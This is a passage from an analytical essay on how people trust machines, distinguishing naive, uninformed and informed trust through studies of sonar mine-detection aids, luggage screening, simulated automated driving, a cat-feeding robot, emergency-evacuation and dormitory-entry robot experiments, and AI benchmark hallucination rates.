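Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, however, the patient's trust may be warranted even though she knows almost nothing about the robot, because her trust depends on the robot's trustworthiness through the surgeon. If the robot were worse, a careful surgeon would not have chosen it, and the patient would not have trusted it. This holds only if the surgeon is careful. If a salesman talked the surgeon into buying the robot, the patient's trust is not warranted, even though she knows and believes the same things.

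A trained operator who has grown complacent is the hardest case for the definitions. For example, a woman who runs the control room of a chemical plant passed her training and can still list the ways the automatic shutdown system can fail, but after six quiet years she no longer believes any of them will happen. She has the evidence but does not treat failure as a real possibility, so her trust is naive by the working definitions. Robinson's studies offer a parallel for calling an expert naive. Robinson and Thorne had wondered whether better-informed family members would avoid naive trust, and found that they did not. Even participants who were health professionals began with it. This is only suggestive, because knowing medicine is different from knowing how a hospital treats families.

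Another operator might believe that the same failures can happen but miss one because she is tired. Her trust is still informed, but her vigilance has lapsed, which Aroyo and colleagues call complacency. If an alarm sounded unexpectedly, she would probably start looking for the fault, while the operator with naive trust would probably assume that the alarm was broken. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports of white water ahead and did nothing. This looks more like naive trust than fatigue, although he may have had beliefs that he did not mention to investigators.

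*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes three terms from Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò that come close to this case. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something without assessing it. Reflective trust follows an assessment of how reliable the person or thing is at a particular task. With paradigmatic trust, a person has stopped making assessments because the earlier ones turned out well. Almost every experienced operator has paradigmatic trust, since nobody can reassess a shutdown system every morning. But operators who have stopped reassessing the system may still differ in whether they treat its failure as a real possibility.

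The last case is a five-year-old child who does exercises with a physiotherapy robot. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2019), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, raise the concern that children, parents and other carers might overtrust healthcare robots. It may never have occurred to a child this young that a machine can give bad instructions. If so, her trust is naive, although she has not overlooked anything she could have been expected to notice. On Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, she arguably does not trust the robot at all, since it is hard to be willing to be vulnerable without knowing that one is. She does trust it on Lee and See's definition, because she expects the robot to help, the outcome is uncertain, and a bad exercise could hurt her.

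An older child knows that batteries run out and toys break, but she may not realise that a robot in perfect working order can still recommend the wrong exercise. Her trust is then naive only about the robot's advice. A friendly robot can mislead her further, because features such as big eyes may increase her trust without being evidence that the robot can identify safe exercises. Malle, Fischer and colleagues point out in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that a robot's surface features can lead people to trust it even when those features aren't valid signs of the ability they are trusting in.

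*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) goes further and argues that people can develop something like trust in a person towards robots that lack the properties needed to be trustworthy in that sense, or that are even untrustworthy. The child may well trust her robot in this way. She may think it likes her and would never let her get hurt. Test results showing that the robot chooses the right exercise 99% of the time would be evidence about its performance, but not about whether it likes her. Her parents' trust may instead be uninformed. They may know very little about the robot but still think it could be wrong, which gives them a reason to stay in the room.

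### Whether the kinds are only degrees of knowledge

A sceptic might say that the three kinds of trust differ only in how much people know about the machine. On this view, people with informed trust know a lot, people with uninformed trust know less, and people with naive trust know the least, so a researcher could measure knowledge instead of using the labels.

Evidence comes in degrees, so any line between informed and uninformed trust divides a continuum. Calnan and Rowe consider a single scale running from unconditional trust to distrust, with conditional trust in between. They also mention a possible U-shaped curve, citing Thorne and Robinson's work on chronic illness. A family whose trust starts high, collapses and then recovers may give the same score at the beginning, when its trust is naive, and at the end, when it is informed. Robinson concludes that kinds of trust may explain more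 than levels do.

A scale of knowledge would fit Robinson's families better than a scale of trust, since they knew more at the end than at the beginning. But it doesn't fit the control-room operator. It would rank her well above a nervous trainee on his first day because she knows far more about the shutdown system, even though he is the one who thinks it might fail. It would also put the lift passenger, who knows that machines fail, near the bottom.

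The operator still knows, in one sense, that a machine may fail, because she would get the question right in an exam. But she has stopped expecting it to matter, which the sceptic can count as a loss of knowledge. This affects how she uses everything else she knows. Unless she thinks the machine could fail, she has no reason to find out how, or to remember it when a gauge gives an odd reading, however much she learned in training. Teaching her more facts might not change this.

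The second question also has borderline cases. Nearly everyone will agree that "anything can fail", but often only as a remote possibility. Someone who says this about their car but would be astonished if it failed does not treat failure as a real possibility. Other people half believe that it could fail, or believe it on some days, and the test does not classify them clearly.

### "Naive" as a reproach

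People with naive trust are often not at fault, though the word "naive" seems to blame them. They might trust naively because of what someone else did or failed to do. The families Robinson describes did whatever the professionals asked and waited patiently for information that never came. NHTSA wrote that Tesla drivers may not have known that glare or fog had impaired the system. In *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, one hypothetical user trusts a bad medical system because its developers marketed it aggressively.

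Other terms could replace "naive trust", but they fit less well. Robb and Greenhalgh, whose study of medical consultations with interpreters Robinson cites, use "hegemonic trust" for trust that people take for granted, without reflecting or considering any alternative. They trace it partly to the social power of the medical profession. This term avoids blaming the patient, but it assumes one explanation for the trust, and the control-room operator did not lose her doubts because a machine had social power over her. "Unconditional trust" doesn't fit either, because a climber who has already stepped off the ledge may trust the rope without conditions while being very aware that it could break. "Naive" has at least been used in this sense since Thorne and Robinson's 1988 paper.

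The word "naive" sounds like a criticism, which makes the three kinds of trust harder to measure. Few people will describe their own trust as naive on a questionnaire, and those who would are probably not naive. Researchers can avoid the word by asking drivers what the car might get wrong on the journey ahead.

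## What informed trust requires

To have informed trust in a system, a person needs evidence about the task it performs, the conditions in which its performance drops, the kinds of error it makes, the consequences of each error, and how to recognize a failure. Suppose a sonar operator is searching for naval mines with software that draws a box around anything that looks like a mine in images of the seabed. She needs to know that the software detects mine-like objects, and that an image without boxes does not guarantee safe passage. She also needs to know which seabeds make it less accurate, such as one strewn with mine-sized boulders.

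The software can box a rock, which is a false alarm, or leave a mine unboxed, which is a miss. A miss is more serious because it may sink a ship, whereas a false alarm may waste a few minutes. The operator can recognize a false alarm by seeing the rock in the box, but after a miss the screen looks the same as it would if the seabed were empty. If she waits for visible signs of failure, she will discover only the false alarms.

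People who know that a system can fail may still be wrong about what its failure would look like. After the GPS antenna cable on the Royal Majesty came loose, the receiver kept displaying positions. An officer who expected a broken receiver to go blank would have taken every new position as a sign that it was working.

Nobody has all the evidence about a system, so the definition needs a standard for how much is enough. A reasonable standard is that the person has enough evidence to recognise when she should check the system or stop relying on it. The operator's trust is therefore informed if she knows that she must search boulder fields herself, but uninformed if she knows only that the software is "very accurate".

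### Why an average is too little

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used a simulated mine-detection aid with two settings. Both settings were correct on 83 of every 100 images but made different errors. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

| Per 100 images, 50 of them with a mine | Low-alarm setting | High-alarm setting |
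|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Alarms that are correct | 87% | 79% |
| Images without an alarm that contain a mine | 20% | 12% |

The settings were about equally good at telling mines from other objects, but they differed in response bias, or how readily the aid reported a mine. If a missed mine is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the low-alarm setting's errors cause 11 × 100 + 6 = 1,106 units of harm per 100 images, and the high-alarm setting's errors cause 5 × 100 + 12 = 512. The operator should then prefer the high-alarm setting, although its accuracy is the same.

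Accuracy also depends on how common mines are. Half of the images in the experiment contained one. If only 1 image in 100 did, and each setting kept the same rates of misses and false alarms, the low-alarm setting would be right about 88% of the time and the high-alarm setting about 76%. However, the low-alarm setting would miss 22% of the mines, compared with 10% for the high-alarm setting. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would miss every mine.

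Accuracy figures for AI models can mislead in a similar way. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many factual questions a model answers correctly and how often it guesses when it should have admitted that it did not know. The second measure, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, though only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

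Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right, which does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 70%, answering 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59% and gives about 18 wrong answers to the other 30 questions. The second has a rate of 4%, the lowest on the benchmark, and gives about one. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in five of the first model's answers is wrong, compared with about one in 70 of the second's.

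After a refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong guess may look exactly like a correct answer. In a pub quiz, a guess carries no penalty and may win a point, but someone asking about the safe dose of a drug would be much better off with a refusal than a guess. She also needs to know how the model does on medical questions, since the overall rate covers subjects from law to software engineering.

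### Systems that nobody fully understands

Many automated systems are already too complex for anyone to understand completely. If informed trust required complete understanding, hardly anyone could have it, and advice to learn a system's capabilities and limits before trusting it would be useless.

Partial knowledge can be enough for informed trust, because people can learn where a system fails without learning everything about how it works. A sonar operator can learn from tests that her mine-detection software finds nine mines in ten on sand and six in ten among boulders, without knowing how it analyses the shadow behind an object. Knowing why it misses more mines among boulders would help her on a seabed where nobody has tested it, but a rough explanation may be enough.

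She also needs to know which conditions the evidence covers. If engineers have tested the software only in shallow water, her trust in it can be informed there and uninformed in deep water. She risks applying the shallow-water figures to deep water without noticing that she has left the tested conditions.

The objection is harder to answer for AI models that people use for almost anything. A tester can list the main errors of a mine detector, but nobody can list every way a model might go wrong while drafting a contract, explaining a rash or repairing a program. Tests of ordinary errors also show little about what will happen if someone tampers with the system. Informed trust in such a model must therefore be limited to particular tasks. A translator who has checked a model's French for two years has good evidence about that skill, but very little about the model's arithmetic.

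Evidence also goes out of date when developers replace a model. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But it scored 14 points lower on one question-and-answer test in the coding index, because it was more likely to omit key facts. A programmer who had carefully learned the older model's limits could have been unprepared for these omissions.

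### Trust at second hand

Most people get their evidence about machines from someone else. The sonar operator did not count the false alarms in the tests herself, and a patient can't run trials of a surgical robot before having an operation. Testers, certifiers and regulators can gather this evidence for them.

Trust based on someone else's assessment of a system is informed if it meets two conditions. The person must learn something about what the system can do, where it fails and what the consequences of failure would be, and must have good reason to believe the source. A certificate that reads only "approved" doesn't meet the first condition, and neither does a surgeon's assurance, without further detail, that a robot is the best available. A patient may still be wise to have the operation, since a careful regulator's approval is a good reason to trust a device.

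A source gives good evidence only if it has checked what it reports. The second officer of the Royal Majesty falsely told the master that he had seen the buoy. His report seemed to be independent confirmation of the ship's position, but it was based on the GPS.

Readers can judge a tester partly by what it publishes about its methods. Artificial Analysis gives the formula for its guessing rate and compares models' scores on published questions with their scores on questions it keeps private. Models that had learned the published questions in training should score higher on those. When the company launched the current version of the benchmark in October 2026, the average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points. The company also warns that most models score lower on this version because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Without that warning, a reader comparing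 old and new scores might conclude that a model had got worse.

Testers' business ties matter too. Artificial Analysis tests Google's models and has also worked with Google DeepMind to launch a different benchmark. This is relevant to people who rely on Artificial Analysis's results because they consider it independent, though it doesn't show that the results are biased.

Knowledge can also protect people who don't have it. If engineers know that a robot is unsafe for a certain operation and the hospital forbids using it for that operation, the patient is safer even if she has never heard of the problem. But if the engineers only record the problem in a report that the surgeon does not read, their knowledge does not help her. The engineers' knowledge does not make her trust informed in either case.

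### Telling people about a system beforehand

If evidence changes how people trust machines, telling them about a system before they use it should have measurable effects. Experiments have found some effects, but they differ between what people say about their trust and what they do.

Knocton and colleagues recruited 70 people from a Canadian university, with an average age of 20, to search sonar images for mines. Each participant judged 100 images with the aid on its low-alarm setting, 100 with it on its high-alarm setting, and two sets of 50 without it. Before each aided set, the researchers told one group, but not the other, what the false-alarm rate would be. Everyone had already heard that the aid was imperfect and had seen examples of its errors, so the experiment compared people with more and less information and did not test people who thought the aid could not fail.

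Participants who knew the aid's false-alarm rate reported somewhat more trust in it and were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings. Those who did not know the rate reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms, although mines were no more common. Disclosing the rate therefore made people's responses more consistent across settings, but it did not make them significantly better at detecting mines.

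The aid did not seem to help either group much. Participants were right on 81% of images with the low-alarm setting, 82% with the high-alarm setting, and 84% in their second unaided set. Knocton and colleagues recommend disclosing the number of expected false alarms, partly to increase trust. But it's hard to see why people should have trusted the aid more when they did about as well without it. The participants were novices, and trained sonar operators might spot the aid's errors more easily.

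Madhavan, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, had 40 students act as airport luggage screeners. They saw 400 X-ray images for four seconds each, and a fifth of the images contained a knife. After each image, an automated aid reported whether it had found a knife, the students gave their own answer, and the program told them whether they were right. The aid was 70% reliable for half the images and 90% reliable for the rest. One group learned only that it would have an automated aid. The other learned how the aid had been developed, what it did, and that it was too new to have an established reputation.

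The students with this background reported more trust, averaging 6.90 compared with 5.59 for the other group. The effect on their behaviour was less consistent. When the aid was 70% reliable, they accepted its reports of "no knife" 74% of the time, compared with 63% for the other group. When it was 90% reliable, the groups did not differ significantly. The students with this background also agreed more often with its reports of a knife, 62% of the time compared with 55%. Madhavan calls this difference significant, but its *p*-value was 0.07, above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

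Madhavan concludes that the information led to more appropriate use of the aid, but this is hard to judge from how often people agreed with the aid. Suppose the 70% aid was equally reliable for bags with and without knives. In 100 bags, it would correctly report 14 of the 20 knives and raise 24 false alarms, so 14 of its 38 alarms, or 37%, would be right. It would correctly clear 56 bags and miss six knives, so 90% of its all-clears would be right. The students therefore had good reason to accept most of its all-clears and doubt its alarms, and agreeing with the aid more often may have been an improvement only for the all-clears. The information they received included no error rates, so it could raise their trust without giving them much of the evidence that informed trust requires.

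In a German experiment on trust after a failure, researchers put 47 people in a driving simulator of an automated car. They told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction during practice, in which the car warned them, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

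Warning people about the car's weakness did not significantly reduce their initial trust, which averaged 5.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.33 among people who were not warned. During the main drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of the participants. Among those who had not been warned, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55, while among those who had, it fell only from 5.75 to 5.67 before rising to 5.83. This fits the idea that failures disturb people less when they already expect some.

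The evidence is limited, however, because these two groups had only 11 and 12 members. The researchers found a significant dip in one group but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them. The informed participants had also experienced a malfunction, so the explanation may have mattered less than the practice. The experiment measured trust only by questionnaire. The car stayed in automated mode for the whole main drive except during the malfunction, so the results do not show whether informed drivers would have chosen better moments to take over.

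To find out whether information improves reliance, researchers need to record trust, use of the system and the quality of the final decisions separately. *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (2026) describes two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, that did this. Participants decided whether a school should close because of expected snow, using a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast. Participants generally reported high trust in the forecasts. The researchers also recorded whether they followed the forecasts and whether they made the right decision.

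### Knowledge does not guarantee good reliance

Robert Hoffman and colleagues describe weather forecasters who look for data that might contradict a computer model's forecast. If a model predicts that a front will reach the coast by noon, for example, a forecaster can check whether the wind at coastal stations has shifted. Unlike the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, this check can expose an error, because the wind reading does not come from the model.

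*Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, based on interviews with 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service, found that they assess the trustworthiness of AI guidance over time rather than automatically. This is easier for them than for people in many other jobs because they have several sources of data and soon see whether a forecast was right.

By contrast, in Munjal Desai and colleagues' research on robots, a trained user left a robot in full automation even though it was failing. One person's behaviour is weak evidence of how common this is, but it shows that training does not always lead people to take over when they should. Someone may learn to operate a robot without learning to recognise its failures.

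A user who recognises a failure may still not take over because they doubt their own skill or are too busy. Users who have not decided beforehand when they would take over have to decide while the robot is failing, when they may have the least attention to spare.

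## Why people trust machines they know little about

Sonar operators and weather forecasters get training, test results and feedback on their mistakes, but most people who use a machine get none of these. A hotel guest who hands her suitcase to a luggage robot has never seen a test of it, and she probably trusts the robot anyway. Her trust is uninformed if she recognises that the robot may lose the suitcase or drop it down the stairs, and naive if this has never struck her as a real possibility.

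### What people go by when they lack evidence

*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) describes trust in a machine as building up in layers. A person starts with a general propensity to trust automation, which comes from her personality, culture and past experience with technology. Before she uses a particular machine, she forms an initial trust in it from whatever information she has, and she adjusts that trust as she uses the machine and sees what it does. In the paper's experiment, a humanoid household robot approached people twice, and they rated their trust in it and indicated how close they were comfortable letting it come. The results suggest that people's general propensity to trust automation affected their initial trust in the robot by influencing how anxious they felt when facing it.

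Neither a trusting disposition nor a calm mood is evidence about the robot. A guest who is inclined to trust machines starts with the same inclination whether or not the luggage robot works. Feelings may matter less with time, though. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which feelings influenced trust most at the beginning, and the machine's performance became more important with repeated use.

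Reputation is more informative because other people have already used the machine. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 186 people what mattered most for trusting a robot, on a scale from 1 (most important) to 6 (least important). Their own experience with the robot came first, with an average of 2.0, followed by its reputation at 3.4 and a demonstration of its skills at 3.5.

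People may also trust a machine because of its maker's name and advertising rather than evidence of what it can do. Ullrich and colleagues recount a crash in China in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a car parked near a guardrail. The driver admitted that he had not been concentrating on the traffic. Tesla's promotion had led him to assume that he had bought a self-driving car, when it was only partly automated. Other Chinese customers reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. Such a demonstration shows that the car can steer itself along one stretch of road on one day, but a customer may conclude that it doesn't need a driver.

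### The cat-feeding robot

A run of early successes can influence trust more than reputation or demonstration. Ullrich and colleagues found this in an experiment with 110 people, mostly students or people with an academic background. Participants imagined being on a 28-day safari after leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, which earned them pictures and interesting facts, and a dull car journey to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it hadn't. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

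Before the safari, some participants watched a video in which the robot prepared the food correctly, and others watched one in which it failed. They also read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews.

| | Average trust (0–10) | Average checks that week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safari | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4, with three failures | 3.4 | 2.6 |

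By the end, 64 of the 110 cats had died. The video and the reviews affected trust mainly at the start. People who had seen the robot succeed began with an average trust of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for those who had seen it fail, but after a week of feedings the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made a smaller difference, which disappeared within a week. Neither had a significant effect on how often people checked or on how many cats died. Of the participants who had seen the robot fail, 52% lost their cat, compared with 64% of the others. With only 110 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

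Most of these participants seem to have had uninformed rather than naive trust. Even in their most trusting week, they checked on the cat 2.3 times on average, and someone who thinks a robot can't fail has no reason to sit through a dull car journey to check. A few people may never have checked, and they are the most likely to have had naive trust, though some of them may not have cared much about an imaginary cat.

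Participants dropped too many checks. Under the rules of the game, checking every second day, or three or four times a week, was enough to keep the cat alive whatever the robot did, because the robot could then never miss two feedings in a row without the owner finding out. Participants averaged nearly that many checks in the first week and well below that number in the third.

Participants had also seen only part of the robot's three-week record. They saw the result of a day's feeding only if they checked, and they made about eight checks on average before the failures began. If failures were random, a robot that failed on three days out of ten would still have about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of passing eight checks in a row. Eight successes are some evidence that a robot works, but they don't show that it is reliable enough to be left alone with a cat for days.

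Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that the risk was fictional and that some might call the design unfair, since anybody would trust a machine after so many successes. They reply that real failures follow the same pattern, because most users never experience one. The ratings after the failure also fit the idea that an unexpected failure damages trust more. At the end of the safari, average trust was 3.0 among people who had read good reviews and 3.9 among those who had read bad ones.

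### When trust without evidence is reasonable

Nobody can investigate every machine they use, so demanding evidence each time would be unreasonable. The hotel guest has good grounds to trust the luggage robot because other people have a reason to notice its failures and act on them, and because she can recover from a failure herself. The hotel would probably have got rid of the robot if it often lost suitcases, and if hers doesn't arrive, she will soon know and can ask the staff to look for it. If the hotel offered a babysitting robot, the same reputation for good service would be much weaker support for trusting it, because she might learn of a failure too late.

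A machine's reputation is also a better guide when the people who praise it have used it the way a new user plans to. A cat feeder, for example, might have hundreds of happy reviews from owners who come home every evening. When it fails, they fill the bowl themselves and may still give it four stars. The same failure could kill the cat of an owner who is away for a month.

Early successes are most informative when they come from difficult conditions. Ullrich and colleagues argue that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and illustrate this with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about 4% of people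 get this right, and the most common answer is A and 4. A driver who tries lane keeping only on freshly painted motorways is doing something similar to turning over the 4. Each trip is consistent with her belief that the system works, but she learns little about how it handles faded lines.

### From appearance to ability

Naive trust can begin with a mistaken belief about what a machine can do. A parent who assumes a robot can hear has no reason to wonder what will happen if it can't. Malle and colleagues explain how people come to make such assumptions.

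People who see a machine show an advanced ability tend to assume it also has the simpler abilities that a human would need for it. When a robot says "Hi, how are you?" to a four-year-old, her parent takes it for granted that the robot can understand the answer, because a person who said this could. In fact, the robot may have no speech recognition at all. If the robot then teaches the child to count, the parent feels able to go and cook dinner, because any human competent to teach a small child would also notice if she were choking on a toy. But the robot may be unable to recognise choking. Malle and colleagues point out that people find it hard to imagine a being with isolated abilities that don't build on one another.

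Gaze can mislead people in the same way. When somebody looks at the cup that a speaker has just mentioned, it is a sign that they are following the conversation. But a simple program can turn a robot's head towards the cup without understanding what the speaker wants. A robot's appearance also affects which abilities people think it has. A torso, arms and fingers lead people to infer that it can perceive, learn, act and communicate, while eyelashes, skin and clothes suggest feelings and a sense of right and wrong.

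In an experiment reported in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, some people gave up a guaranteed gain to follow a humanoid robot's suggestion. Participants chose bricks of different values in a game with the robot. On the first move, two bricks had the highest possible value, but the participant could see only one of them. The sensible choice was to take it, because no hidden brick could be worth more. When the robot indicated the hidden one, participants chose that instead in around 30% of cases, although the experimenter had said at the start of the session that a new program was controlling the robot. The paper attributes this to overtrust but acknowledges that people may have wanted to be kind to the robot, which would have led to the same choice.

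Knowing that a robot is a machine does not always stop these reactions. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which researchers showed children that a robot was a mechanism, and the children still treated it as socially as those who had not seen this. That doesn't prove they believed it was alive. Malle and colleagues also note that people often answer a robot's greeting to be polite or to play along. A parent who says goodnight to the robot may know that it can't hear her. Her beliefs about the robot matter when she acts on them in deciding whether to leave it alone with her child.

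### Designed objects and apparent agents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the design stance predicts a machine's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as an agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do if it were reasonably rational. For example, one can correctly predict that a thermostat will switch on the heating by knowing that an engineer designed it to do so below 18 degrees, or by supposing that it "wants" the room to be warmer and "believes" that it is cold.

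People think of different failures depending on which of the two stances they take. A parent who thinks of a home robot as a designed object may wonder about flat batteries, blocked sensors, and tasks its makers never planned for. If she thinks of it as an agent, she is more likely to worry about what makes people untrustworthy, such as dishonesty or ill will. If the robot then seems friendly, she may dismiss these worries and feel that she has dealt with the risk, even though a sensor could still be blocked.

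The intentional stance is often the only practical one. Hardly anybody could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its code, but a player can expect it to protect its queen. The stance becomes risky when a person moves from predicting the machine's behavior to relying on its goodwill. She can also go wrong without attributing any intentions to the machine if she considers only its builders' intentions, because well-meaning people can still build a robot that breaks down.

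### The evacuation robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room to complete a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the journey was uneventful. The robot led others into the wrong room and circled twice before going on to the right one. For several, it stopped moving and an experimenter told them that it had broken down.

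While each volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through was in another direction and had exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The other volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures, including one in which the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. Wagner and colleagues,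 two of whom had worked on the experiment with Wagner, give slightly different totals. They count 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure, and all 13 who had not, as following or standing by the robot.

The researchers had expected the earlier failures to discourage people from following the robot. In their computer simulations of an evacuation, many participants stopped using a robot after it had guided them badly. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* describes a later experiment with a real robot, which again found very high compliance.

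In that 2023 study, researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people under various conditions, and 95% followed the robot's guidance.

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard report that most participants in the first experiment gave one of two reasons for following the robot. Some thought the robot had better information than they did, and others thought nobody would or could have programmed it to mislead them. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) adds that several participants said the illuminated sign made the robot seem more legitimate.

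Some participants may not have trusted the robot at all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers considered: people may have known that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Wagner and colleagues report that several participants explained away the risk as part of the experiment, and that others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were concentrating on the robot, and if they didn't realise that they had a choice, following the robot is weak evidence of trust.

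### Naivety or respect for authority

People who had seen the robot fail had some good reasons to follow it anyway, even though doing so looks naive. People who find a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" in an office building expect that someone responsible has put it there. Wagner (2021) points out in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that exit signs can't take account of where a fire is. A robot might, and a good evacuation robot would contradict the sign if the marked exit were blocked. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency.

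The robot's earlier mistakes also didn't prove that it would give bad directions. Aroyo and colleagues separate trust in a robot's physical capabilities from trust in the information it provides. A volunteer who blamed the circling on clumsy steering could still think that the robot knew where the exits were. Going to the wrong room is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the robot didn't know its way around the building.

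The belief that nobody would program such a robot to lead people astray is closer to naive trust. It rules out bad intentions by the designers but not a fault, which was the obvious danger for people who had just watched the robot get lost. Some participants followed the robot even though an experimenter had apologised that it was "broken again" and sent them on to the room without it. The authority of the robot's label doesn't explain their behaviour well, because the experimenter, a more direct authority, had told them it wasn't working.

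Participants began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, much as a lift passenger gives no thought to failure until the cabin lurches. Wagner observes that people in an emergency tend to react to a robot without considering its performance. Someone who spends half a minute in a smoky corridor without considering that the robot might fail can still believe that it might. Uninformed trust in an apparently official robot therefore plausibly explains the behaviour of most of the 26 people in the main experiment. The case for naive trust is strongest for the few who followed a robot they had heard was broken.

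The researchers could have settled more of this by asking each volunteer, before the alarm, what might go wrong if the robot had to lead people out of a fire. A volunteer who said it might get lost again, and then followed it, would have had uninformed trust.

### The robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested whether students would let an unknown robot into a building with restricted access. In March 2016 they placed a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories, where residents needed a card to open the door. Signs warned residents not to let anyone follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked passers-by to let it in or, if it was already inside, to let it out. In some trials it carried cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company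 the researchers had invented, and said it was making a delivery.

| Request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made a large difference to people who were alone. Students who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies. The disguise gave the robot a purpose, one of Lee and See's three bases of trust, but the purpose was false, and anyone could have faked it by buying cookies and printing the logo.

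Students who suspected a bomb still helped the robot in 13 of 15 trials, compared with 51% of the trials in which nobody mentioned one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it would be odd if suspecting a bomb made students more willing to open the door. The interview questions may also have contributed to the difference. According to one description in the paper, the researchers asked students who helped about their "concerns or hesitations", but asked those who refused only why they had refused. Helpers therefore had more prompting to mention a bomb, and some may have thought of it only when asked.

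Booth and colleagues define overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, and they count every successful entry as a case of it. That count doesn't fit the definition for the students who suspected a bomb. If they really suspected one while they held the door, they didn't believe the robot was harmless, so their trust can't have been naive about that danger, and perhaps they didn't trust it at all. Booth and colleagues suggest that these students may have assumed someone else would deal with the problem, since the dormitories had staff and security guards. One student admitted to letting the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

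People who don't think of any danger are more likely to trust naively. According to *automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, only one person stopped to consider whether the robot had permission to enter. This was presumably the student who asked it, "Do you have swipe?" The robot repeated its request, and the student's group let it in. But people are generally careless about whom they let through doors. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. It's impossible to say how much of the students' behaviour had to do with robots, because there was no comparison in which a human stranger asked to enter the same dormitories.

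### Fluent AI models

An AI model usually has no face or arms, so users have only its prose to judge it by, but they can still infer other abilities from how well it writes. A person who explains a tax rule clearly has usually checked it, has some idea of how sure he is, and would ask about any missing detail that changed the answer. A user who gets an equally clear explanation from a model may assume the same of the model. With a capable model this assumption will often be correct, which makes it harder to notice when the model has answered from memory and guessed.

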